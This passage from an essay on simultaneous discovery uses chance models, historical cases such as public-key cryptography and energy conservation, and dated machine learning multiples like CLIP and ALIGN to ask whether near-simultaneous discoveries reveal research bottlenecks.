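Diaconis's story is a clear case of a community failing to find something for decades. It may not be typical, since newspapers don't report on problems that both sides solved. American mathematicians began citing Soviet papers much more often once the isolation ended. But the overall number of papers and the citations to them changed little, which would be surprising if the Soviets had many major results that Americans lacked. The most important results may have reached the Americans despite the isolation, or the Americans may have found them on their own.

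Clancy suggests taking the hundred most-cited Soviet papers that never reached the West and checking how many had an American counterpart. That would measure how often important results are rediscovered over decades, which none of the surveys does.

We can date both the secret and the public discovery of public-key cryptography, a technique that lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. At GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, James Ellis showed in 1970 that it was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ kept their work secret until 1997.

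Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with essentially the same method as Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a method almost the same as Cocks's. The gap was about six years for the idea, two for Williamson's method and between three and four for Cocks's. The two practical methods appeared in public in the opposite order, so the sequence was less fixed than a strict version of the first reading implies.

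Gaps of two to six years suggest a much higher h than the typical discovery has in Clancy's calculation. But this case has a selection problem too. We know about the work at GCHQ largely because outsiders repeated it and made it famous, which left the agency little to protect. A secret discovery so unusual that nobody repeats it may stay in the archive.

### Important discoveries draw more teams

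The most serious objection to the second reading is that the surveys mostly describe average discoveries, which aren't very important, while several of the same sources show that valuable targets attract more competition. In Hill and Stein's data, papers from the protein races averaged 26 citations in the following five years, compared with 17 for other projects. In Hagstrom's survey, frequently cited scientists were more likely to say that someone had anticipated them. Clancy reports that more valuable patents more often led examiners to reject a later application.

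Citations come after a discovery, so they can't show that scientists recognized its importance beforehand. A protein that many groups study also has many groups to cite work on it. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein therefore predicted each structure's citations using only information available before the work began, such as how many papers already existed on the protein and whether it occurs in humans. Structures with higher predicted citations attracted more teams, took less time to complete, and were of lower quality. According to Clancy, the most popular group of proteins had almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group.

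Still, most of the important structures had no rival at the last stage. A paper from a race had a 14.8% chance of being among the most-cited tenth of papers from its year, compared with 8.3% for other papers. Because races were rare, these percentages imply that only about 8% of the most-cited papers came from one. The true share with a serious rival must be higher, for the same reasons that the overall count is too low. But important structures evidently didn't always have a close rival.

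Clancy concludes that redundancy is high when people can see in advance that an idea will matter, and low for nearly everything else. On this view, the main developments in science and technology would have happened anyway, but the smaller ones could easily have been different. The important discoveries that could most easily have been missed are those whose value became clear only afterwards. Few people were looking for them, so if one researcher had given up, another might not have found them for decades. These are the best candidates for what the AI safety researcher John Wentworth calls "singular" discoveries, which nobody else was close to making.

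This fits most of the evidence. Physicists knew after 1938 that a chain reaction might be possible and would be hugely important, and several teams working separately derived the same formula. Armies and governments had long struggled to distribute secret keys safely, and people outside GCHQ repeated its discoveries within a few years. By contrast, a result in one of Kolmogorov's specialties might have looked important only to people he had trained.

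The numbers behind the conclusion are less certain. Clancy chose the 10% yearly chance for important papers as an illustration and did not measure it. It may be too low for structural biology, where Hill and Stein's subset of projects linked to top journals had an 8.1% risk within months. Nobody has a comparable figure for discoveries that unexpectedly turned out to be important. An important discovery can also easily seem like an obvious target in hindsight, particularly if several people made it. A fair test therefore has to use what people wrote or worked on beforehand, as Hill and Stein did with proteins.

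Some advances in machine learning had a goal that everybody could see, such as making fewer mistakes on a public image-recognition test. Others, such as the Transformer, are harder to classify. Its team was working mainly on machine translation, a goal shared by many other groups, but the design became important mostly for other reasons. Rival groups would probably have improved translation without it, though not necessarily with a design that worked so well for other tasks. We can judge whether the field's main advances mostly met visible goals or were mostly surprises by checking the dated record of who else was working on each one and what they were trying to do.

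## The case that simultaneity reflects shared information and chance

A dated record can show that several people were close to a discovery, but not why. On the third reading, a simultaneous discovery is weak evidence about bottlenecks, because chance and shared information can produce one no matter which input a field is short of.

### Price's apple pickers

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested the simplest chance model in 1963. In it, 1,000 blindfolded people each reach into a tree with 1,000 apples and grab one at random. The apples are possible discoveries, and the people are researchers. Some apples end up with several hands on them, and many with none.

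Each picker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of grabbing a given apple. With so many pickers and such a small chance, the number of hands on an apple very nearly follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

Here k is the number of people who reach for a given apple, and μ is the average of k across all the apples. With μ = 1, 36.8% of the apples are found by nobody, 36.8% by one person, 18.4% by two people and 6.1% by three. Many discoveries can therefore be made more than once while many others are missed.

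| Average pickers per apple (μ) | Nobody | One | Two | Three | Multiples as a share of apples picked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 9.0% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 5% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 18.4% | 6.1% | 42% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 14.9% | 22.4% | 22.4% | 84% |

If researchers missed only 5% of the available discoveries, μ would have to be about 3, and 84% of the discoveries they made would be multiples. By Potter's stricter count, 38% of historical inventions were multiples, which corresponds to a μ of about 0.9 and implies that inventors missed 41% of what was available. Merton would presumably have answered that publication stopped many researchers who were already working toward the same discovery, so the true μ is higher than the record suggests.

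*Select Publication Abstracts* describes Simonton's report of a 1978 test of Price's model on two lists of multiple discoveries, one by Merton and one by Ogburn and Thomas. The model predicted almost all of the variation in how many people independently made each discovery. Simonton inferred that many possible discoveries never happen, so the course of science is largely indeterminate. Luck also seemed to matter so much that the "great genius" theory did no better than the theory that social conditions determine discoveries.

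A second study, in 1979, compared three explanations using data on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. It examined how many discoverers each multiple had, overall and within each discipline, and whether eminent scientists took part in more multiples or more often came first. Chance explained the data best, followed by the zeitgeist, meaning the intellectual conditions of the time.

The good fit is less informative than it sounds. Lists of multiples leave out discoveries made only once and those nobody made, so Simonton could compare the model only with counts of two or more. If the tree had another 1,000 apples that nobody could reach, the number of apples with two, three or four hands on them would stay the same, but the share left on the tree would rise from 37% to 68%.

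Price's picture also leaves out time. An apple that everyone misses this year is usually still there next year. If 1,000 people came back each year and reached just as blindly, only 5% of the apples would be untouched after three years. So the model gives a good reason to expect missed discoveries, but it can't show how long they stay missed.

### Crowding

Researchers aren't blindfolded, of course. Some discoveries are easier than others, and some attract more attention. Suppose 800 of the pickers reach at random among the same 200 apples, and the other 200 pickers reach among the remaining 800. There is still one picker per apple on average, but the results are very different:

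| | Everyone reaches at random | 800 pickers crowd around 200 apples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apples nobody picks | 368 | 627 |
| Apples one person picks | 368 | 170 |
| Apples two to four people pick | 261 | 129 |
| Apples five or more people pick | 4 | 74 |
| Multiples as a share of apples picked | 42% | 54% |

The crowded pickers find 373 different apples instead of 632, but a larger share of their finds are multiples. A high rate of multiples can therefore be a sign that a field is searching too narrowly.

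Crowding also produces a much longer tail than the Poisson distribution does. Li and colleagues found a tail like this in four datasets, including Merton's list, which Simonton had fitted with a Poisson distribution. Both results may be right, because most multiples have only two or three discoverers, and a Poisson curve can match those closely while missing the few cases with many more.

The long tail is compatible with inevitability, as Li and colleagues think, but only for some discoveries. In the crowded example, 98% of the 200 popular apples get picked, compared with only 22% of the others. The long tail comes from the popular apples, so it isn't evidence that the rest were inevitable too. This fits Clancy's view that redundancy is high mainly where people can see in advance that an idea will matter.

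### Reading the same papers

Researchers need some signal of where to look before they crowd onto a problem. Mathematics is a good place to study such signals because mathematicians have often solved the same problem at about the same time, even when the problem needed no computer. In *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?*, Lipton (2011) wondered how two people can solve a problem at almost the same time after it has stayed open for decades.

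In the same post, computer scientist Ken Regan offered a chance model, essentially the constant-rate model, that counts a second proof as independent only if it arrives before news of the first has spread. Regan looked at five famous pairs of independent solvers, whose problems had been open for 6 to 53 years, about 25 on average. If news takes a year to spread, the chance of a second independent proof is about 1 in 25. Lipton remained puzzled, because pairs seemed more common than that among the big results in the fields he knew best.

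The mathematician Tim Gowers replied in the comments that a problem's difficulty doesn't stay constant. Other people's results improve the tools, and a hopeless problem becomes reasonable to work on. Suppose nobody can make progress on a problem for 24 years, and then a new tool raises the rediscovery rate h to 1 per year. The average wait is still 25 years, but once somebody has a proof, the chance of another within a year is 63%, compared with 4% if the rate had been constant.

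Another commenter gave the example of the HOMFLY polynomial, which helps to tell knots apart. In the fall of 1984, four groups of mathematicians sent a journal this new result within a few days of each other. The editors were satisfied that the groups had worked completely independently, but all four were among the mathematicians who had just read Vaughan Jones's work, and they had taken their inspiration from it.

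Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, calls this kind of shared source an "unlocking idea" and gives several more examples. Three independent proofs of one theorem about Moufang loops, a type of algebraic structure, appeared around 2003, and all three depended on a 70-page classification from 1987. In 2013, Yitang Zhang and James Maynard made independent advances on the gaps between prime numbers, building on a breakthrough from 2005.

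Close contact between researchers can also reduce the number of multiples. Whitty suggests that when a proof needs a large body of specialized theory, only a small group can use it at first, and its members coordinate their work. A shared paper may therefore lead to four simultaneous results in one field but a sensible division of labor in another.

Some pairs of discoveries have no obvious common source. The Bernoulli numbers, a sequence useful for adding up powers of whole numbers, appeared in a posthumous book by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and in one by Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713. Whitty cites historians who examined the possible contacts and think the two discoveries were independent. Chance could explain the one-year gap, since we would expect to find a few such coincidences in the whole history of mathematics.

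Researchers can influence each other without passing on any part of a solution. Lipton said he would understand the coincidences if researchers had learned even one bit of information, that somebody had solved the problem. A mathematician who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true may spend half the time looking for a counterexample. News of a proof frees that time and may draw in others who had thought the problem hopeless. Galileo, for example, built his first telescope in 1609 after hearing reports of a Dutch one.

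This makes independence hard to check. Kim and colleagues used acknowledgments of parallel work as their test, but these rarely show when the authors first heard of that work or whether hearing of it changed what they did.

Machine learning researchers read the same preprints (papers posted online before peer review), often start from the same public code, and try to improve scores on the same benchmarks, or standard tests. They also submit to the same conferences. Two groups that began similar projects five months apart may post their papers in the same week because both were working towards the same deadline.

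### Twelve discoverers of energy conservation

Counting discoverers makes sense only if they discovered the same thing. In 1959 the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn described the discovery of the law of conservation of energy, which became a standard example of simultaneous discovery by many people. He named twelve pioneers and asked why so many of them had come close to the law between 1830 and 1850.

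Katzir (2019) explains in *Employment Before Formulation* that Kuhn credited only four of the twelve with both a general statement and quantitative applications: Robert Mayer, James Joule, Ludvig Colding and Hermann von Helmholtz. The other eight either dealt only with the exchange of heat and work or lacked a quantitative concept of energy. In a passage that Whitty quotes, Kuhn wrote that this was "not really the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation" but a rapid and often disorderly emergence of its elements.

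The historian Yehuda Elkana took the objection further in 1970. By Katzir's account, he argued that the scientists had worked on different problems and reached different results. An English group studied how efficiently one kind of power could produce another, which led them to show that heat is a form of motion. A mostly German group was interested in how animals produce heat and in philosophical questions about what nature conserves, which led Helmholtz to a mathematical law.

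Sadi Carnot, one of Kuhn's pioneers, is an example of how wide the differences were. His 1824 theory of the steam engine held that heat does work by moving from a hot body to a cold one, and that the engine uses none of it up. This is incompatible with turning heat into work, although Bowler and Morus (2020), in *The Conservation of Energy*, note that Carnot's unpublished manuscripts show that he later changed his mind.

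Colding, a Danish engineer, held a principle that differs from the modern conservation of energy, because he included mental activity among the forces whose total stays constant. Kragh (2009), in *Conservation and controversy*, quotes an 1856 lecture in which Colding concluded that the forces of nature must be in continuous decline because the growth of intellectual life was using them up.

But some of the pioneers did find the same thing. Joule and Colding both measured how much work produces a given amount of heat, and Colding began his experiments without knowing of Joule's. Joule's 1845 figure was about 14% above the modern value, and Colding's 1847 figure was about 12% below it. They made the same discovery if what counts as the discovery is that number. Kuhn's list supports at most four discoverers of the general law, and it reaches twelve only by counting people who found "essential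 parts" of it.

Modern counts also require choosing how similar two papers must be to count as twins. According to INSEAD Knowledge, Bikard supplies four measures of similarity with the dataset of paired papers, including how alike the texts are and how many months separate them, so users can set their own threshold.

Kuhn also offered three reasons for the timing: the growing number of known processes that turn one force into another, the interest in engines, and *Naturphilosophie*, a German philosophy of the unity of nature. Katzir reports that later historians rejected two of them. Physicists already knew of many conversion processes in the late eighteenth century, and closer study found no link between *Naturphilosophie* and any of the important contributors. Engines mattered to Joule but not to Helmholtz. INSEAD Knowledge still presents Kuhn's explanation as fact despite these objections.

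In July 2026 the historian Kenneth Caneva proposed a different set of causes in *Kuhn Revisited*, a conference paper that expands the list to twenty pioneers. One was the wide acceptance of heat as molecular motion. Another was a muddled argument by the chemist Justus von Liebig about a "vital force" in living things, which prompted Mayer and Helmholtz to think about where organisms get their energy. Caneva also found that nearly all of the pioneers had contact with some of the others or knew of their relevant work, which suggests that shared information partly explains the most famous large multiple in physics.

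### Gaps that publication cuts short

As the constant-rate model showed, a short gap can hide a long delay. Suppose that, if no news got out, the second person to make each of ten discoveries would finish 1, 2, 3, 9, 18, 30, 48, 72, 120 and 240 months after the first. Suppose also that news takes six months to spread and that everybody who hears it stops.

The record then contains three multiples, with an average gap of two months, and seven singletons. If we removed the first discoverer in each case, the average delay would be 54 months. The recorded gaps are accurate for the three pairs, but it would be a mistake to assume that a second discoverer was also about two months behind on the other seven discoveries.

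In the constant-rate model, if u is the time news takes to spread, the average recorded gap is

1/h − u / (e^(hu) − 1)

As h gets smaller, this approaches u/2. For slow discoveries, the average recorded gap is about half the time that news takes to travel, whether the true delay would have been ten years or a hundred. Cutting that time from a year to two weeks would shorten the average gap from about six months to about one week, without making the research any easier. Short gaps in machine learning may partly reflect how quickly researchers post and read preprints. Real gaps will often be somewhat longer than the model implies, since a rival who has nearly finished will usually publish anyway.

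Discoveries published together may also have been made years apart. Charles Darwin worked out natural selection by about 1838 but didn't publish it. Alfred Russel Wallace reached the same idea in 1858 and wrote to Darwin, and colleagues presented their papers together that July, about twenty years after Darwin's discovery. The two men also shared a source. Brooke notes in the London Review of Books that both remembered the economist Thomas Malthus at a critical moment.

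Some discoveries are repeated because later researchers never hear of the first one. *Re-inventing Willis* traces the history of the branching process, a mathematical model of how a population grows or dies out when each member leaves a random number of offspring. Irénée-Jules Bienaymé and Antoine Augustin Cournot described it in the 1840s. Francis Galton and Henry Watson rediscovered it in the 1870s, and five more people or groups did so between 1922 and 1944.

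The paper counts a rediscovery only if the later person reached the same result in the same way, so a loose definition can't easily explain the repeats. The long gaps between discovery and rediscovery are probably closer to the true waiting times than the gaps in any number of near-simultaneous discoveries, but they come from a hand-picked set of models that people did rediscover. They are also hard for the zeitgeist theory to explain. *What's in a name?*, a history of a rediscovered concept in biochemistry, points out that accumulated knowledge doesn't explain discoveries that come years or decades apart.

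### When a shared cause is informative

Defenders of the first reading can reply that a shared cause points to the bottleneck, if we can tell whether the cause was a machine, a dataset or a paper.

The knot polynomial is a fairly clear case of a discovery held back by the lack of an idea rather than a lack of computing power. According to the commenter who described it, mathematicians could easily have found it in the 1960s, using a simple relation between knots that differ at a single crossing. They had no reason to look there until Jones's work gave them one.

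The delay after the shared source also matters. The advances on prime gaps came eight years after the paper that made them possible, and the theorem on Moufang loops came about sixteen years after the classification it relied on, so something else may also have been missing in the meantime. Around 1980, Georgy Egorychev and Dmitry Falikman independently proved a conjecture from 1926, both using an inequality that had been available for more than forty years. The inequality helps explain why their proofs were alike, but not why both came around 1980.

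When a new chip and an influential paper arrive in the same year, the most useful groups to study are those that had one without the other. If researchers who had the paper but only old chips also made the discovery, the new chip wasn't necessary. If they tried and failed until they got the chip, it probably was necessary. The effect of a paper released with its code and training data is harder to interpret, because everyone who downloads it gets the idea and the dataset together.

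## Near-simultaneous, late and single discoveries in machine learning

Machine learning is a good field for checking dates because researchers usually post a preprint as soon as a paper is ready, and the server records the date. The six multiples below are well-known examples rather than a fair sample, but they can show how long each discovery took once its ingredients were public, and whether its discoverers had anything that others lacked. Each gap is the time between the first public versions of one work and the next, whether preprints or announcements.

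### Two tricks for networks with random steps

A variational autoencoder is a pair of networks that learns to produce new examples similar to its training data, such as images of handwritten digits. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns the list back into an image. For each number, the encoder gives a mean μ and a spread σ, and the program draws the number z at random from the bell curve they describe. Training a network requires working out how a small change in each of its settings would change the error, and the random draw between the encoder and the decoder makes that calculation difficult.

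The solution, now called the reparameterization trick, is to draw a number ε from a fixed bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1, and then compute

z = μ + σε

The result has the same distribution as before, but z now depends on μ and σ through ordinary arithmetic. Raising μ by 0.1 raises z by 0.1, and raising σ by 0.1 changes z by 0.1ε, so the training program can calculate how to adjust the encoder.

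*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) described the reparameterization trick in December 2013, and *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, 2014) described it the following month. Maddison and colleagues credit a third team, Titsias and Lázaro-Gredilla, with introducing it independently in 2014.

Much of the mathematics was old. Rezende and colleagues trace their rules to theorems from 1958 and 1964. They note that Opper and Archambeau used them in 2009 and that Graves applied them to large neural networks in 2011. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, add that Salimans and Knowles used a similar reparameterization in 2013.

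Slow hardware doesn't explain the wait either. Kingma and Welling needed 20 to 40 minutes per million training images on a single ordinary processor. At that speed, training on ten million images, or about 170 passes through the standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, would have taken three to seven hours. A computer ten times slower would have needed one and a half to three days. My best guess at the cause is that few researchers combined neural networks with this kind of statistics until deep learning became popular around 2012.

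The reparameterization trick works for quantities that vary smoothly. It fails when a network has to choose one of several options, because a small change in the settings usually leaves the choice as it was and occasionally flips it. An older method, the Gumbel-Max trick, makes such a choice by adding random noise of a particular kind to the logarithm of each option's weight and picking the highest total. Both teams behind the 2016 pair replaced the last step with a smooth version:

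Xₖ = exp((log αₖ + Gₖ)/λ) / Σᵢ exp((log αᵢ + Gᵢ)/λ)

Here αₖ is the weight of option k, Gₖ is its noise, and λ is called the temperature. At a low temperature, one option gets nearly all of the total, as in a real choice. Raising the temperature spreads the total across the options, and small changes in the weights then have small effects that training can use.

The two teams derived the same distribution, with the same density formula, but used it slightly differently in training. They also shared some background. Andriy Mnih, on the Concrete team, had co-written two earlier methods for the same problem, and Shixiang Gu, on the Gumbel-Softmax team, had co-written another. Jang and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Maddison for the Gumbel-Max trick. Both teams tested their method by predicting the bottom half of a handwritten digit from the top half. Maddison and colleagues mention that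 Kočiský and colleagues had tried almost the same thing in 2016 with Gaussian noise.

### Learning from images and captions

OpenAI's CLIP and Google's ALIGN used captions from the web to learn to recognize images. Each has an image network and a text network that turn their inputs into lists of numbers. Training makes the numbers for a picture resemble those for its own caption more than those for the other captions in the batch. The trained model can then sort pictures into categories without labeled examples of them, by comparing each picture with phrases such as "a photo of a dog".

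*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reported that CLIP classified 76.2% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labeled training images. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reported 76.4% for ALIGN.

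Researchers had been trying to train models on image captions since at least 1999. Radford and colleagues describe CLIP as a simplified version of ConVIRT, a method for medical images that Zhang and colleagues had published in October 2020. Jia and colleagues, who built ALIGN, also name ConVIRT as one of their inspirations. ConVIRT and similar projects had trained for a few days on at most 200,000 images, while CLIP used 400 million pairs of images and text and ALIGN used 1.8 billion.

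The availability of compute and data doesn't quite explain the timing of this discovery, because at least one company had comparable resources more than two years before CLIP. The largest CLIP model took 18 days on 592 graphics chips, or about 29 chip-years, and the largest of the best-performing type took about 8. In 2018 Mahajan and colleagues used 19 chip-years to train a model on the hashtags of Instagram photos, and they trained on as many as 3.5 billion photos.

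It didn't have such an efficient way to learn from free text. Radford and colleagues first trained a network to write the captions. This network learned to recognize ImageNet categories three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted only which words appeared. Matching pictures to captions was another four times more efficient. If that twelvefold saving held at full scale, the caption-writing method would have needed roughly 100 chip-years to do what the best model did with 8.

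The two projects probably began independently. Jia and colleagues could hardly have assembled 1.8 billion pairs and trained ALIGN in the 37 days between OpenAI's announcement of CLIP and their own preprint. They did know about CLIP before they finished the conference version of their paper, which compares the two models. Which came first depends on the date we use. OpenAI announced CLIP in early January 2021 but didn't put its paper on the preprint server until late February, about two weeks after ALIGN appeared there.

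### Straighter paths and faster text

In the fall of 2022, three groups found nearly the same way to train image generators. They pair a sample of random noise x₀ with a real image x₁ and draw a path between them. The simplest is a straight line:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁

As t goes from 0 to 1, the point moves from noise to image at a constant velocity of x₁ − x₀. The network is given a point on the line and the time t, and learns to predict the velocity. Many lines pass near each point, so the network learns their average velocity, and following these averages turns new noise into a new image. Earlier methods of this type had to simulate the whole path at every training step.

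Xingchao Liu, Chengyue Gong and Qiang Liu at the University of Texas called the method rectified flow. Michael Albergo and Eric Vanden-Eijnden at New York University called theirs stochastic interpolants, and Yaron Lipman's group at Meta and the Weizmann Institute called theirs flow matching. The three methods share a training rule but allow different families of paths. Two of the three groups were at universities and ran their tests on standard image collections, so a shortage of compute probably doesn't explain the timing. All three drew on diffusion models, which had recently become popular.

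Speculative decoding speeds up a language model without changing what it writes. A large model normally produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it spends much of each step reading its weights from memory. It can therefore check several proposed tokens in about the time it takes to write one. So a small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together.

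If the small model gives a token x probability q(x) and the large model gives it p(x), the program accepts a guess of x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). If it rejects the guess, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)). Accepted guesses produce x with probability min(p(x), q(x)), and replacements add the remaining max(0, p(x) − q(x)). The total is p(x), the same as when sampling from the large model alone.

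Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias at Google published speculative decoding in November 2022, and Charlie Chen and colleagues at DeepMind published the same rule for accepting drafted text about two months later. Google's team made a model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) generate text 2 to 3 times faster, and DeepMind's team sped up a 70-billion-parameter model by 2 to 2.5 times.

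In 2018 other Google researchers had proposed guessing several tokens and checking them in parallel, and in 2019 Google had released the 11-billion-parameter model, so the hardware and most of the idea were available years earlier. The rising cost of running large models may have made the problem more attractive. The launch of ChatGPT can't have prompted at least the first paper, which appeared the same day.

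### Reasoning models after o1

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). It published charts in which accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to reason, but it didn't publish the method.

On January 20, 2025, two Chinese companies released similar models, DeepSeek with R1 and Moonshot AI with Kimi k1.5, and both published their methods. At the core of both methods, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, a program marks the final answer, and training makes the reasoning behind correct answers more likely. Many people had expected this to need something more elaborate, such as a search through possible lines of reasoning or a second model that grades each step. DeepSeek had tried both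 without success, and Moonshot reported that it didn't need them.

R1 and Kimi k1.5 seem independent of each other, but neither was independent of o1, whose success was the kind of one-bit hint that Lipton described. DeepSeek and Moonshot had both shown early reasoning models in November 2024, about ten weeks after o1. DeepSeek had published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics in February 2024, so it might have developed a reasoning model without OpenAI's example, though nobody can say how much later.

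Compute was not a great obstacle once a strong base model existed. DeepSeek later said the reasoning training took about 147,000 chip-hours, around 5% of the 2.8 million used to train the base model. But DeepSeek had released that base model only in December 2024, and the same training might have improved a weaker one much less.

### What the dates show

| Discovery | First public versions | Gap | What the teams wrote about each other | Shared starting point | Rough compute and data |
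| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variational autoencoder | Dec 20, 2013; Jan 16, 2014 | 27 days | Each team calls the other's work independent or simultaneous | Theorems from 1958 and 1964; Graves's 2011 method | Small image sets; hours on one processor |
| Concrete and Gumbel-Softmax | Nov 2 and 3, 2016 | 1 day | Each team acknowledges the other's parallel work | Reparameterization and Gumbel-Max tricks | Small networks; handwritten digits and letters |
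| CLIP and ALIGN | Jan 5 and Feb 11, 2021 | 37 days | Jia and colleagues call CLIP closely related and compare results | ConVIRT, October 2020 | 400 million and 1.8 billion pairs; hundreds of chips |
| Rectified flow, stochastic interpolants, flow matching | Sept 7, Sept 30 and Oct 6, 2022 | 23 days to the second, 29 to the third | Lipman's group calls the other two concurrent | Diffusion models and continuous flows | Standard image sets; within reach of universities |
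| Speculative decoding | Nov 30, 2022; Feb 2, 2023 | 64 days | Google's team later called DeepMind's work independent | Parallel guessing, 2018 | Existing large models plus a small one |
| Reasoning by reinforcement learning | Jan 20, 2025 (both) | 0 days | Both compare their models with o1 | o1, 130 days earlier | About 147,000 chip-hours for R1, plus the base model; checkable problems |

Some of these gaps are short partly because the papers had the same conference deadline. Both 2016 papers went to a conference with a November 4 deadline, and all three 2022 image papers went to the same conference, whose deadline that year was September 28. Google also owned both laboratories in the 2016 and speculative decoding pairs, so the researchers may have picked up hints about each other's work that were never made public.

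The waits before the first discovery are more informative than the gaps after it. Speculative decoding came four years after its closest predecessor, and the variational autoencoder more than two years after Graves's paper. If the field had been making such discoveries at a rate of four per year ever since the predecessor appeared, the chance of a four-year wait would be e^(−16), or about one in nine million. So the rate was probably low for most of that time and then rose, as Gowers suggested for mathematics. In these two cases, it seems to have risen because more people cared about the problem.

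CLIP fits the first reading better because it appeared 95 days after ConVIRT. But OpenAI must have begun collecting its data well before then, and this kind of contrastive training had been public since 2016. We also choose the "last prerequisite" with hindsight, and a different choice can change the wait by years.

### Discoveries that came late

Lists of multiples tend to leave out discoveries that people could have made much earlier, or that somebody did make but others ignored. The best-known example is backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how much each connection in a network contributed to an error, working backwards from the output one layer at a time.

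Seppo Linnainmaa described the general calculation behind backpropagation in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970, as a way to track rounding errors. Paul Werbos proposed a version in his 1974 doctoral thesis and later applied it to neural networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published versions in 1985, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous with a 1986 paper. That paper came 16 years after Linnainmaa's thesis and about 25 years after control engineers did similar calculations in the early 1960s.

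Slow computers can't fully explain the delay. In one demonstration in the 1986 paper, a network learned 100 facts about two family trees in 1,500 passes. The data fit on a page, and the network had around 600 connections, so training took roughly half a billion arithmetic operations. The CDC 6600, a supercomputer on sale since 1964, could do up to three million a second and would have finished in perhaps ten minutes. Time on such a machine was expensive, and a researcher would have needed many runs, but the experiment was possible in 1970.

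Few people were looking, because interest in neural networks had fallen after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about their limits in 1969. Many of the networks people did study used units that were either on or off, and the calculation doesn't work for such units. The two publications in 1985 and the famous one in 1986 came as interest revived, so here too a cluster of discoveries followed an increase in the number of people looking.

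Diffusion models had a shorter delay. They learn to remove noise from images a little at a time, and can then produce a new image from pure noise. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed them in March 2015. Yang Song and Stefano Ermon arrived at a closely related method in 2019 by a different mathematical route. Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel made diffusion models competitive with the best image generators in June 2020, more than five years after the first proposal.

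Ho and colleagues trained their model for small images in 10.6 hours on hardware they described as similar to eight of the leading graphics chips of the time, or about 85 chip-hours. If a 2015 chip was ten times slower in practice, four of them would have needed about nine days. The training images came from a collection published in 2009. A determined group in 2015 would therefore have had adequate hardware and data, although trying out many designs would have been slower.

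Most people working on image generation in those years were improving generative adversarial networks, a rival method from 2014 that already produced sharper pictures. Diffusion also needed some better design choices, such as training the network to predict the noise. More people working on it might have found these modest ideas sooner, so inattention seems to be the main cause of the delay. But a sensible researcher in 2016 had little reason to work on diffusion, which is easy to forget in hindsight.

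The delay in correcting the scaling laws is harder to blame on a lack of interest. A scaling law predicts how a model improves as it gets more parameters, data or compute. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used such laws to work out how to use additional compute. They advised that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only about 1.9 times as much text.

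In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that when the compute for training a language model increases tenfold, the model's size and the amount of training text should each grow by about 3.2 times. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model that used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla did better on most tests. For the 26 months after OpenAI researchers recommended using most additional compute for larger models, OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and others had been training language models that were too large for the amount of text they used.

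These companies had the chips, the text and a strong financial reason to get the answer right. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, but later researchers reproduced both results with models of under a billion parameters and traced most of the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues had counted compute and tuned their training runs. The hardware of 2020 was more than enough to find the error. Apparently nobody looked hard enough, because everyone had read the same paper, which seemed to settle the question. Some laboratory may have known better and kept quiet, but the models the others released don't suggest the knowledge was common.

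This case counts against the strict form of the first reading, since the prerequisites were in place and many capable people had an interest in the answer, yet finding it took more than two years. It also shows that shared information can delay a discovery as well as lead people to make it at about the same time.

### The transformer as a possible singleton

The transformer is perhaps the best candidate for an important singleton in machine learning. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published it on June 12, 2017. The standard networks for language at the time were recurrent, meaning they read one word at a time and kept a running summary. A transformer processes all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics chips because they do many calculations in parallel. In a step called attention, it compares each word with the others and takes a weighted average of their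 contents.

No other group seems to have published the transformer design independently, but "Attention Is All You Need" may have prevented that by appearing first. We can learn more from how close other researchers already were. Researchers had used attention in translation since 2014, and some had tried attention without recurrence in 2016. The newest major component, layer normalization, which keeps signals at a steady scale, had been public for less than eleven months when the paper appeared.

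At least one rival team also wanted to remove recurrence so that a translation system could train in parallel. Researchers at Facebook published such a system five weeks before the transformer. It relied mainly on convolutions, which combine neighboring words, and used attention only to connect the two languages. The transformer was therefore a multiple if the discovery is defined as fast translation without recurrence, but it may have been a singleton if the discovery is defined as a network built almost entirely from attention.

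Compute did not limit the original result. The larger version trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips, and the main English–German dataset had been public since 2014. The design appeared within a year of its newest ingredient, so the timing is compatible with the first reading, though the choice of design might still have depended on a few people.

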